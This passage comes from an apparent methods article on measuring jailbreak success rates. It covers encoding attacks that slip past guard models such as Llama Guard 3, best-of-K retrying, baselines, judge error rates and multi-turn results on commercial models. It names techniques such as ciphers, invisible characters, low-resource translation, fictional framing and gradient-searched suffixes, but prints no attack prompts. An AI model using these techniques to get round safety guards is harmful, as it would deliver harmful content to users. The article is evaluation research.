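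The probe appeared to work on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard under an ordinary significance test, but most of these results were false. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters against 74 for the others, and longer texts have longer encodings, so the probe could score well by reacting to length. Controlling for length left 6 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 7 for WildGuard. The team then counted an encoding only if the probe did clearly better on it than on encodings that the guard's base model (the general model its developers built it from) couldn't decode at all. Finally, they tested the probe only on requests that weren't in its training data. This left 3 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 4 for WildGuard.

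The most dramatic finding of the team's first analysis did not hold up. Llama Guard 3 had seemed to decode 77 of 100 harmful requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places, and to block none of them. Its base model couldn't decode any. The remaining effect is much smaller. For text with invisible characters between the letters, Llama Guard 3 recovered the content but returned "safe" for about 8 requests in 100, and WildGuard did so for about 7. The team reports the guards' decoding of ciphers as unmeasured, since the probe found no reliable trace of the content but a more sensitive one might.

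### From guards to the models they protect

Zhang, Feng and colleagues say that their results are not evidence about the models behind the guards. The guards' block rates can't be applied to those models, because a guard that can't decode a harmful request fails by letting it through, whereas a model that can't decode it passes by giving no harmful answer.

A guard's failure to decode a cipher does no harm if the model can't decode it either, but if the model can, the attacker gets an answer. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The Devil is in the Context* about AI agents, which may understand encodings that a detector doesn't, but they add that a detector may still reject a text because it looks suspicious. The two guards in *Unread or Unenforced?* evidently didn't do this with ciphers, since they passed almost all of them. That study also cites an attack by Fairoze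 and colleagues that got past four production systems with prompts that the protected model could decipher but a fast filter couldn't.

The design does carry over. A test of an encoding on a model needs these conditions, with the same settings and judge throughout:

- the harmful requests in plain text, which give the baseline compliance rate
- the same plain requests inside the wrapper
- the encoded harmful requests inside the wrapper
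- encoded harmless requests inside the wrapper
- a decoding check, in which the tester asks the model to write out the original text and do nothing else

The harmless requests should also go to the model in plain text, since a model that refuses half of them in plain text will probably refuse many of them when they are encoded.

### Checking that the model can decode

The decoding check needs its own scoring rule. Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran the check on the guards' base models, because the guards themselves can only return verdicts. They first required an exact match with the original, but this rejected genuine decodings. Their revised rule also accepts a close match, normally one that is at least 75% similar by character and contains at least 60% of the meaningful words. The word requirement matters because many requests open with the same phrases, so a model that recovers the opening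 and invents the rest can produce a text about 90% similar to the original without the harmful part. They also flagged replies that only copied the encoded text.

A model might decode a harmful request but refuse to write it out, and the tester would then mistake the refusal for an inability. Running the check on harmless requests as well helps to catch this, because a model that decodes 90% of the harmless texts but only 20% of the harmful ones is probably refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports both rates for four small open-weight models and four encodings. The two rates were within 2 points of each other in fifteen of the sixteen combinations. In the other, Tülu-3 decoded 88% of the harmful texts and 78% of the harmless ones. These models, at least, don't seem to have refused to write out harmful texts they could decode.

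The models decoded none of the texts in two of the four encodings but still refused nearly all of them, harmful and harmless alike. So even an outright refusal doesn't prove that a model understood the request.

The check can also fail to detect that a model understood a request. In *Blind, Not Weak*, the target models could restate only 3 to 4% of the requests placed inside computer code. Yet that attack was one of the most successful in the study, averaging a 36% success rate even with a guard in place. A model may act on a request while completing a program and still fail to summarise it when asked. A high decoding rate is therefore good evidence that the model can read the texts, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it can't.

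### What each pattern of results supports

The table below gives invented results for six models. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of requests that each model answered, and the fifth shows the percentage of texts it decoded. We assume that every model answers nearly all harmless plain-text requests.

| Model | Plain harmful | Plain harmful in wrapper | Encoded harmful | Encoded harmless | Decoded | What the results support |
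|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 45 | 90 | 92 | The encoding overcomes refusal |
| 2 | 44 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 92 | The model is permissive or the requests are mild, and the encoding adds nothing |
| 3 | 4 | 44 | 45 | 90 | 92 | The wrapper overcomes refusal, with or without the encoding |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | The model can't read the encoding, so the test doesn't measure its safety |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 88 | 92 | The model reads encoded requests and refuses the harmful ones |
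| 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 92 | The model can read the encoding but refuses almost anything written in it |

Models 1, 2 and 3 all have an ASR of 45%, and models 4, 5 and 6 all have an ASR of 2%, so only the other conditions distinguish the models within each group. Those conditions also point to different repairs. The developer of model 1 needs to extend refusal training to encoded text, but this would do little for model 3, where the problem is the wording of the wrapper.

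Model 5 has the strongest case for being called safe against this encoding. Model 6 is equally safe against it today, but only because it reacts to the form of the message. Model 4 can't read the encoding, so its result shouldn't count as a success for safety training. The tester could report Model 4 as untested on this encoding and try another that it can read.

A model may also appear to decode almost nothing and still give many "harmful" answers. It may be decoding more than the check reveals, as with the requests inside computer code, or the judge may be marking garbled or irrelevant answers as successes. Someone has to read the responses before drawing any conclusion about the encoding.

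### Equal success rates, different effects

Take two more invented models, C and D. A tester sends each of them the same 200 harmful requests in three forms.

| Share answered | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 3% |
| Plain in wrapper | 42% | 5% |
| Encoded in wrapper | 45% | 45% |
| Effect of the encoding | 3 points | 40 points |

A ranking by ASR would put the two models level. But C is permissive, and the encoding hardly changes what it gives away, while D is strict and loses most of its protection. The wrapper adds 2 points to each, so the effect of the encoding is the encoded rate minus the rate for plain requests in the wrapper. The difference between the two effects is:

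(45 − 5) − (45 − 42) = 40 − 3 = 37 points

Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. It measures how much more the encoding weakens D than C, which neither ASR can show. It is also noisier than an ASR, because it combines four measured rates. If the errors in those rates are independent, the 95% margin on the 37 points is about 12 points either way, compared with about 7 for a single rate of 45%. The 37-point difference is well above that margin, but a difference of 8 points would not have been convincing. The ceiling that limits the Resilience Gap applies here too, but C was far from reaching it.

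The decoding check could still change the interpretation. Suppose D decodes every text but C decodes only half, and C gives no harmful answers to the texts it can't decode. C's 45 harmful answers per hundred requests must then all come from the 50 it decoded, a rate of 90%. If C's rate is 42% on both halves when the requests arrive as plain text in the wrapper, the encoding raises the rate by 48 points on the half C decodes and lowers it by 42 points, to zero, on the other half. These changes average to the 3 points in the table.

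So C's small effect would not be evidence that its safeguards resist encoding. The 3-point figure is right for an attacker who uses C today, but 48 points is a better warning for a developer about to release a version of C that decodes everything. The tester can calculate the 48-point figure only if she records which texts C decoded and compares the conditions on those same requests. The requests must be the same because the texts C can decode may be the short, simple ones, which it might answer more or less often than the others even in plain English.

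### Checking the encoded text itself

All of these conditions assume that the encoded text still contains the request. If it doesn't, the model can't answer the request however well it decodes. For an encoding with an exact rule, the tester can check this with a round trip, using a program to decode every text and compare the result with the original. This shows whether the tester made the attack correctly. Asking the model to decode the text is a separate check of whether the model can use it.

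Zhang, Wang and colleagues needed both controls. They tested eleven encoding attacks, five in text and six in images, on two models that accept text and images. They decoded all 120 of their stored Base64 texts and recovered each original request exactly. One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, can't decode Base64, so the attack had no real chance of working on it. Because the decoding check had ruled out a fault in their encoder, they could attribute the failure to the model.

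Another of their attacks translated the requests into classical Chinese. No fixed rule can do this, so they used an AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the translator. When they inspected the results, they found that it had returned a refusal instead of a translation for 26 of the 100 harmful requests. The test had included these refusals as attacks, although they could only fail. The same thing happened with 24 requests in a further set of 100. Counting the rows would not have revealed the problem, because every row contained some text.

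An error like this makes a model or a defence look safer than it is. If 20 of the 100 rows had succeeded, the reported ASR would have been 20%, but the rate among the 74 real translations would have been 27%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mainly reported how many requests at least one of the eleven attacks could break, so a single faulty attack affects their results less. They left the faulty rows in, disclosed them, and recalculated their combined success rates without the classical Chinese attack, which changed the rates by 0 to 6 points.

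Before running their test, Maple and colleagues discarded prompts whose transformation was invalid or incomplete and replaced them with valid prompts made with a different attack from the same category. This keeps failed encodings from counting as safe responses, but it also changes the mix of attacks, so the rate describes the category rather than any one attack within it.

The closest equivalent to a round trip for a translation or paraphrase is to have a person or another model restate the request in the new text, then compare that with the original request. This can miss a lost detail, but it would have caught all 26 refusal messages.

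## One attempt compared with 392

In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues published a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and alters only the settings that control how the model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat they reported an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automatic search for strings of characters to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues later examined the experimental set-up and found that the two attacks had very different numbers of attempts.

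For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of search on each request and generated one response using the string from the last step. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 per request. An automatic scorer picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed only that one. The two results aren't comparable, because the 31% estimates how often a single response is harmful, while the 89% approximately estimates how often at least one of 392 is.

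### How chances add up

Counting a request as a success if any of K attempts succeeds is called best-of-K. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request with probability p each time, and the responses are independent. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and K responses all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per response | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 392 |
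|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If p is 0.01, the model refuses 99 times in 100, yet the request counts as a success 98% of the time at K = 392. If a model complied with each request only once in a thousand responses, the rule for Generation Exploitation would give an attack success rate of 32%, about the same as GCG's rate with one response per request.

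In Generation Exploitation, p can vary between combinations of settings, but the formula still gives at least 98% if p never falls below 0.01. The formula doesn't apply to attacks that revise the request after each refusal, because their attempts aren't independent.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG also gets 392 chances. The GCG search produces a string at each of its 500 steps, so a tester could try 392 of those strings and count a success if any works.

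### A flat average and a rising best-of-49

Generation Exploitation might have scored so well because some settings make a harmful answer more likely, or only because it had so many tries. To find out which, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They drew 49 responses per request from each of the 49 combinations, so they could compare many responses under one combination with a single response under each.

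Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each word choice, mattered more than any other setting. On the 13B model, the single-response ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high scores came from combining varied output with many tries, and that the settings alone did little. The 7B model fits this conclusion less well, because its single-response rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

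When each method gets one response, GCG's 31% success rate is higher than the altered settings' 20%, although the two figures come from different teams' runs.

A flat average and a rising best-of-49 can both hold because requests differ in how easily they succeed. Take an invented set of 100 requests at two temperatures:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per response, 20 easy requests | 100% | 80% |
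| Chance per response, 80 hard requests | 0% | 5% |
| Single-response ASR | 20% | 20% |
| Best-of-49 ASR | 20% | 94% |

The higher temperature makes the easy requests succeed less often, but over 49 tries at least one is still almost certain to work. The hard requests go from no chance of success on each try to a small one, which gives a 92% chance of at least one success over 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern in their data. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests, while more of the others rose from practically zero to slightly above it.

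We therefore can't convert a published single-response ASR into a best-of-K rate by putting the average into the formula. With an average of 20%, the formula gives almost 100% at K = 49 in both columns, which is 80 points too high for the low temperature.

### Repeating the plain request

If an attack gets K attempts, the baseline should get K attempts too. For this matched baseline, the tester sends the plain request K times, with the same settings and judge as the attack, and counts a success if any response passes. Suppose a model answers 5% of requests when asked plainly once, 60% when asked plainly 50 times, and 70% when an attack gets 50 attempts. The attack seems to add 65 points over the single-response baseline, but 55 of those points come from repeating the request.

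The large study by Chu and colleagues, with the 160 often mild requests, had this problem. They allowed each of 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request but measured the baseline with one response. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no attack, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The strongest attack in the original study had reached 88% on that model, with a margin of 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%.

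Chouldechova and colleagues caution that they used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable, though they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. Also, unless Chu and colleagues ran their attacks at a temperature of 2.0 as well, the baseline matches the attacks in number of attempts but not in temperature.

The judge's accuracy matters more here than in a single-response test because its mistakes accumulate over attempts, as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes. With 50 independent responses per request, it would mark 39.5% of requests as successes even if the model never gave a harmful answer. High temperatures also produce more garbled text, which some judges misread. A tester who has checked a judge only on single responses therefore doesn't know how far to trust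 its best-of-50 rate.

Nguyen and colleagues ran their own repeated-request experiment in 2026, under more ordinary conditions. They sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. The share of requests it answered rose from zero with one response per request to 50% with 100, according to a language-model judge. A trained classifier put the share with 100 responses at 80%, and a program that only looked for refusal phrases put it at 100%. One of the researchers also read through responses and put it at about 42%, using informal, subjective criteria.

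Even the 42% is far from zero. If every request had the same chance of success, a 0.7% success rate per response would give a 50% success rate over 100 attempts. A test with one response to each of the 50 requests would then show no successes about 70% of the time. Real requests surely differ, so the 0.7% is only an illustration, but it shows that a single-response test can find no successes even when the risk over many attempts is substantial. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. They leave this as a hypothesis because some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted.

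### When both sides may retry

Determined attackers do retry, which is a good reason to measure best-of-K. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that because attackers can automate thousands of attempts, the success rate after many attempts is a better indicator of real risk than the rate after one. The GCG comparison was unfair because it gave one side 392 attempts and the other side one, not because it measured best-of-K.

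How well best-of-K describes a real attacker depends on the type of harm. An abusive message is easy to recognise as usable, but someone who wants technical instructions may be unable to tell which of 392 answers is correct, in which case the success rate overstates how much the answers help them. The attacker also needs either a service that tolerates hundreds of harmful requests or an open-weight model, which they can run themselves without a request limit.

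Two attacks with the same K can also take different amounts of computation. GCG runs 500 steps of search before the model produces the one response that counts. A tester could reasonably compare attacks at equal computation instead, as long as she says so and measures how much each attack uses.

In their other follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna-7B. Originally, DeepInception, which sets the request inside layers of fiction, got one response per request. Rewriting, which rephrases the request over several rounds, got up to 25, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each. In the revised test, DeepInception got five responses per request and rewriting got one search of up to five rounds.

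| | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% | 66% |
| Rewriting | 64% | 16% |

Rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. The experiment can't show how much of this change came from the number of responses, because rewriting was also cut from five starting points to one. Each round builds on the one before, so a search that starts badly may stay bad, and five rounds in one search aren't equivalent to five fresh tries. The limit of five also doesn't count the calls rewriting makes to a model to rephrase requests and check for refusals. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full runs, so they make no claim that the same gap would appear again.

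The DeepInception figures are easier to interpret, since only the number of responses changed. If each response had a 32% chance of success for all 50 requests, five independent responses would have produced at least one success for about 85% of the requests. The observed rate was 66%, which suggests that, as with Llama 2, some requests succeed easily and others hardly ever.

### Success at every budget

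Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve instead of a single rate. The curve shows the share of requests with at least one success after one attempt, two attempts and so on, up to the limit of the test. Readers can then compare two attacks at whatever number of attempts they consider realistic.

Such curves can cross, so which attack is stronger can depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. One makes random changes to the letters of the request, and the other adds text written by a trained model to the end. The random changes did worse with one attempt but had overtaken the trained model by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%.

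Running 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues developed SABER, a method that predicts the rate from about 100. Simply putting each request's observed success rate into the best-of-K formula doesn't work for a request that failed all 100 times. The formula would give it a zero chance of success at any K, even though its real chance per attempt might be one in 500.

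SABER instead estimates how the chances are spread across all the requests. It assumes that they follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the expected share of requests that survive N attempts, and for large N that share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The version that worked best starts from the rate measured at n attempts:

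predicted ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 70% of requests after 100 attempts, and the fitted α is 0.4. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the remaining 30% by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4. That leaves 12%, so the predicted ASR is 88%. If α were 0.2, more of the remaining requests would be very hard to break, and the predicted ASR would be 81%.

Feng and colleagues checked predictions for 1,000 attempts against measured rates in twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. SABER was off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. SABER's largest error was about 6 points. They also used the formula in reverse to calculate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given rate. For the random letter changes on Llama 3.1 8B, SABER predicted that 466 attempts would reach 95%, and the measured number was 484.

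These predictions depend on the assumed shape. Under a Beta distribution, no request has a chance of success of exactly zero, so every attack eventually reaches a 100% success rate. Some requests may be impossible to break, for instance because a filter always blocks them, so Feng and colleagues describe an extension that caps the rate. But 100 failures can't distinguish a request with no chance from one with a chance of one in 10,000. *Depth, Not Breadth*, a July 2026 study of another attack, tried a variant of the model with such a cap, but it didn't fit. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail succeeded rarely, which a single Beta curve couldn't represent, so the study drew no conclusions beyond the 100 attempts it had run.

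SABER also predicts the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones. If a judge mistakes one harmless response in a thousand for a harmful one, then after a thousand attempts per request it would count 63% of the requests that never draw a harmful response as successful attacks. SABER could therefore predict the judged success rate accurately and still be a poor guide to actual harm.

### The settings of an attack

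Attempts can also vary the attack itself. Most attacks have settings, such as a choice of template or a number of rounds, and papers often report only the combination that did best. In May 2026, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, proposed that researchers also report the average over all the combinations they tried and the union, meaning the share of requests that at least one combination broke. They summarise the gap between best and average as:

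Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

PAIR is an attack in which a second model repeatedly refines the request. The tests used three templates and one to three rounds. On Mistral-7B, the best of the nine combinations had a 69% success rate and the average was 39.7%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.425. With three rounds, at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of requests.

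Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept that the best case is meaningful, but point out that an attacker can also switch to another combination when the best one fails. Only the union accounts for this, so the fact that attackers will use the best combination isn't enough reason to report the best case instead.

But the union is also a best-of-K rate, so it needs a matched baseline. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal take the gap between 69% and 88% as evidence that different templates break different requests. Repeating one template three times would also have raised the rate, and they don't report that comparison. With one round, the templates scored 19%, 17% and 24% on Mistral-7B. Three independent attempts with those chances would succeed at least once 49% of the time, and the measured union was 48%. The templates may complement each other, but chance across separate attempts would produce about the same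 rate.

Their other case shows why the plain baseline still matters. The attack teaches the model a letter code within the conversation and then sends the request in that code. Across 36 combinations of settings on Mistral-7B, the best reached 81%, the average was 16% and the union was 100%. One setting is defined as the number of letters the code leaves unchanged. The 81% came from setting it to 26, which by that definition means the code changed no letters. Among the 30 combinations that changed some letters, the best reached 28% and the average was 6%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal give no rate for plain requests, so the code may have contributed little to the 81%.

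### Single messages and whole conversations

The choice of estimand also changes the ranking of models in a more recent case from Cisco, the networking company. In May 2026, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reported tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang attacked each model both with single messages and in conversations where the attacker could react to refusals. According to Cisco, ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations.

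The two tests rank the models differently. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from about 18% for single messages to 73% for conversations, and GPT-5.4's from low single digits to nearly 25%. The Claude models also rose from low single digits, to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34.05% to 7.89%, the lowest conversation rate of all, according to digit.fyi. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

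The conversations allowed more attempts than the single-message test and also used different attacks, so the difference in success rates can't be attributed to extra attempts alone. The single messages used procedures such as paraphrasing, while the conversations used strategies such as gradual escalation and splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. Nova 2 Lite resisted the conversations better than the single messages, which couldn't have happened if the conversations had only added chances to the single-message test. The single messages were already attacks, so their success rate isn't a baseline compliance rate.

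Both rates can still help someone choose a model. Amy Chang, who co-wrote the report, told Help Net Security that "Real adversaries won't stop at the first refusal", which is a reason to use the conversation rate for a public chatbot. Nova 2 Lite did better than GPT-5.4 on that rate. For a product that accepts one message and keeps no history, the single-message rate is closer to what an attacker could do on each try, and GPT-5.4 did far better on it. The attacker can still send another message, so the buyer would also want to know how quickly the single-message rate rises with repeated attempts.

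## Translated requests scored by three judges

Two testers can run the same attack on the same models, with the same number of attempts, and report success rates of 96% and 3% if they use different judges. Nguyen and colleagues obtained both figures in their main benchmark. They tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 harmful requests, so each attack had 150 combinations of request and model.

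The attack with the two figures translates the request into a low-resource language, one with little written text for a model to learn from. As with an encoding, the attacker hopes the model understands the text but has learned to refuse mainly in English. The researchers tried four languages for each request and translated the replies back into English.

They then applied three judges. Keyword matching counted a request as answered if at least one of the four replies contained none of the phrases on a list of refusals. A trained classifier, borrowed from the Generation Exploitation study, gave a risk score to one reply per request, which a separate scoring model had picked. It had learned from pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The remaining judge was Qwen3-30B, a language model that followed the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a published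 scoring scheme. It decided whether each reply was a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rated how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the reply was, from 1 to 5. The published scheme combines these as:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A score above 0.5 counted as a success, so a reply rated 3 and 3 failed, while one rated 4 and 3 passed. Under the instructions, a reply with nothing relevant to the request also counted as a refusal.

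The table gives the number of successes out of 150 for three of the attacks and for the plain requests. In the persuasion attack, a model rewrites the request using persuasive techniques.

| | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| DeepInception (fiction) | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Persuasion | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| Plain requests | 19 | 2 | 12 |

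Translation was the strongest of the eight attacks according to keyword matching and the classifier, and the weakest according to Qwen3-30B. The judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier accepted far more translated replies than Qwen3-30B did, but it rejected every reply to DeepInception, while Qwen3-30B accepted 56 of them. Even keyword matching doesn't always give the highest count. On Vicuna, it counted 46 successes for persuasion and Qwen3-30B counted all 50, presumably because a reply can include an apology or a warning and still help.

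### What the translated replies contained

When judges disagree, someone has to read the replies to find out which of them is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the 50 replies from Vicuna that the scoring model had picked for the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, probably because it treated translation as the task. For example, a request for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer came back as a garbled version of the same sentence.

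The classifier had counted 40 of those 50 replies as successes. Only 19 of the 50 did anything other than translate the request, so at least 21 of those 40 successes must have been false. Keyword matching can produce the same error, because a translated request contains no refusal.

Qwen3-30B's verdict on translation is much closer to what the reviewed replies contained, but this doesn't prove it was right to accept only 3 of Vicuna's 50. It may have missed real answers among the rest, and Nguyen and colleagues say nobody has checked its accuracy in this setting. The same model also wrote the persuasive requests and guided the PAIR attack, so it wasn't a fully independent judge of either.

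A paired baseline doesn't solve the problem. These are the rates for Vicuna on the same 50 requests:

| Judge | Plain | GCG | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 4% | 36% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT | 24% | 34% | 6% |

As scored by Qwen3-30B, GCG had only five more successes in 50 on Vicuna than plain requests did, and translation had nine fewer, even though translation had four attempts and the plain request had one. As scored by the other two judges, translation had 35 or 38 more successes than plain requests. Subtracting the plain-request baseline removed none of this disagreement, because the judges' mistakes were concentrated in the translated replies.

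### How a judge's errors enter the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are real successes, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It finds 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly adds 45 of the 900 failures. The measured ASR is 13.5%, although the true rate is 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

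expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

A tester who knows both error rates can solve this for the true rate:

true rate = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. In the example it gives (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 10%, as it should.

If the judge has the same error rates on plain and attacked responses, the false positives partly cancel when the tester subtracts the baseline. What remains is:

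measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, an attack that truly adds 20 points appears to add 16. The measured effect is too small but has the right sign, and the judge would still rank two attacks correctly if its error rates were the same for both.

### An effect that comes only from the judge

Suppose an encoding has no effect, so the true rate is 10% with and without it. The judge's TPR is 90% in both conditions. Responses to encoded requests are often garbled or off topic, and the judge's FPR on them is 20%, compared with 5% on responses to plain requests.

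| | Plain | Encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes the judge finds | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Failures it marks as successes | 4.5% | 18.0% |
| Measured rate | 13.5% | 27.0% |

The encoding seems to double the success rate.

The correction works here if the tester uses the right FPR for each condition. If she averages the two FPRs and applies 12.5% to both, the corrected rates are 1.3% and 18.7%. The false effect grows from 13.5 points to 17.4 because the correction divides the difference by TPR − FPR, which magnifies any error it doesn't remove.

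Judge errors can also hide a real effect. Suppose an encoding raises the true rate from 10% to 30%, but the answers are encoded too, and the judge recognises only 40% of the harmful ones. With an FPR of 2% throughout and a TPR of 90% on plain responses, the measured rates are 10.8% and 13.4%. Such errors may be one cause of the negative gaps in the MLCommons results.

Overall accuracy isn't enough to rule out such distortions either. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of each model's responses. The measured rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. It makes mistakes equally often on both, but they are mostly misses on the first and mostly false alarms on the second.

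### Error rates that differ by attack and by model

Human labels show that differences like these occur in practice. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks on four models with 200 harmful requests. Five graduate students judged the responses, settling disagreements by majority vote, and the researchers compared their labels with those of seven existing automatic judges.

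The CodeChameleon attack wraps the request in code and a decryption task. The students found that it succeeded on 2% of requests on Vicuna, the lowest rate of the five attacks. Matching refusal phrases gave it a 94% success rate, the highest of the five. More capable judges also got the order of attacks wrong. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a judge based on GPT-4 put CodeChameleon at 50% and TAP, an automated search for rewordings, at 22.5%, while the students put them at 6.5% and 10.5%.

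These rates show that the GPT-4 judge's FPR depended on the attack. For CodeChameleon, the judge must have marked at least about 47% of the failures as successes, even if it identified every real success. For TAP, its FPR was at most 25%, even if it missed every real success. The same reasoning shows that its FPR also depended on the model attacked, since for CodeChameleon it was at least 37% on Llama 2 and at most 15% on Vicuna.

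The gap between people and judges exists partly because the students required detailed and correct guidance, while several judges were built to detect harmful content or policy breaches. The published rates may also contain mistakes. Six of the seven judges have identical rates for PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4o mini, which looks like a copying error. The examples above don't use those figures.

Chouldechova and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which two of the judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another study they cite found that measured success rates fell as models wrote longer responses, which could be because judges make different errors on long texts.

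### Testing the correction on MLCommons' judge

For version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues published the error rates of their judge against human labels. The judge marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Its FPR was therefore 0.379 and its TPR 0.836. They chose it from several candidates as the best balance of the two errors, and tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to produce more false alarms. Putting its error rates into the formula gives:

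expected rate = 0.379 + 0.457 × true rate

With these error rates, the measured rate would be at least 37.9%, apart from chance, even if every response were safe. The benchmark's measured rates were only 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack, so the correction gives impossible true rates of −59% and −42%.

Maple and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it uses only their published figures. It shows that the judge's error rates on the benchmark's responses must have differed from its error rates on the labelled ones. It doesn't show that the researchers measured anything incorrectly. A measured rate is a weighted average of the TPR and the FPR, so it must lie between them. Unless the judge missed nearly all the unsafe responses, its FPR must have been below about 11% on plain responses and below about 19% on attacked ones.

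The likely reason is the mix of responses. The labelled set had 859 responses from 15 requests, ten attacks and twelve models. Maple and colleagues say that responses to attacks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. That could explain the lower FPR on plain requests, but it can't by itself explain the lower FPR on attacked ones, since the labelled responses also came from attacks. A judge's FPR also depends on what share of the safe responses are easy to recognise. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of clear refusals and 40% of other safe responses. Its FPR is 38% if clear refusals make up 5% of the safe responses, and about 9% if they make up 80%.

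The published gap of 7.57 points therefore can't be reliably corrected. Dividing it by 0.457 would give a true gap of 16.6 points, but that assumes error rates inconsistent with the measured rates. The true gap could also be zero. If 5% of responses were truly unsafe in both conditions and the TPR was 0.836, an FPR of about 7% on plain responses and 15% on attacked ones would produce the published rates. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the gap of about 21 points for the three smaller models would need a much larger difference in FPR. But it can't be ruled out from the labelled set, which doesn't measure the judge's errors on plain responses.

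Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but argue that the judge was stable enough for grading. They grade a model by dividing its unsafe-response rate by that of a reference model, which they say is intended to absorb part of the error common to both. Division handles this error less well than subtraction, because a shared FPR doesn't cancel in a ratio. If the reference model has a true rate of 2%, another model has 8%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% on both, the true ratio is 4, which would earn the grade "Poor". The measured rates are 11.6% and 16.4%, a ratio of 1.4, which earns "Good".

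### Comparing judges on the same responses

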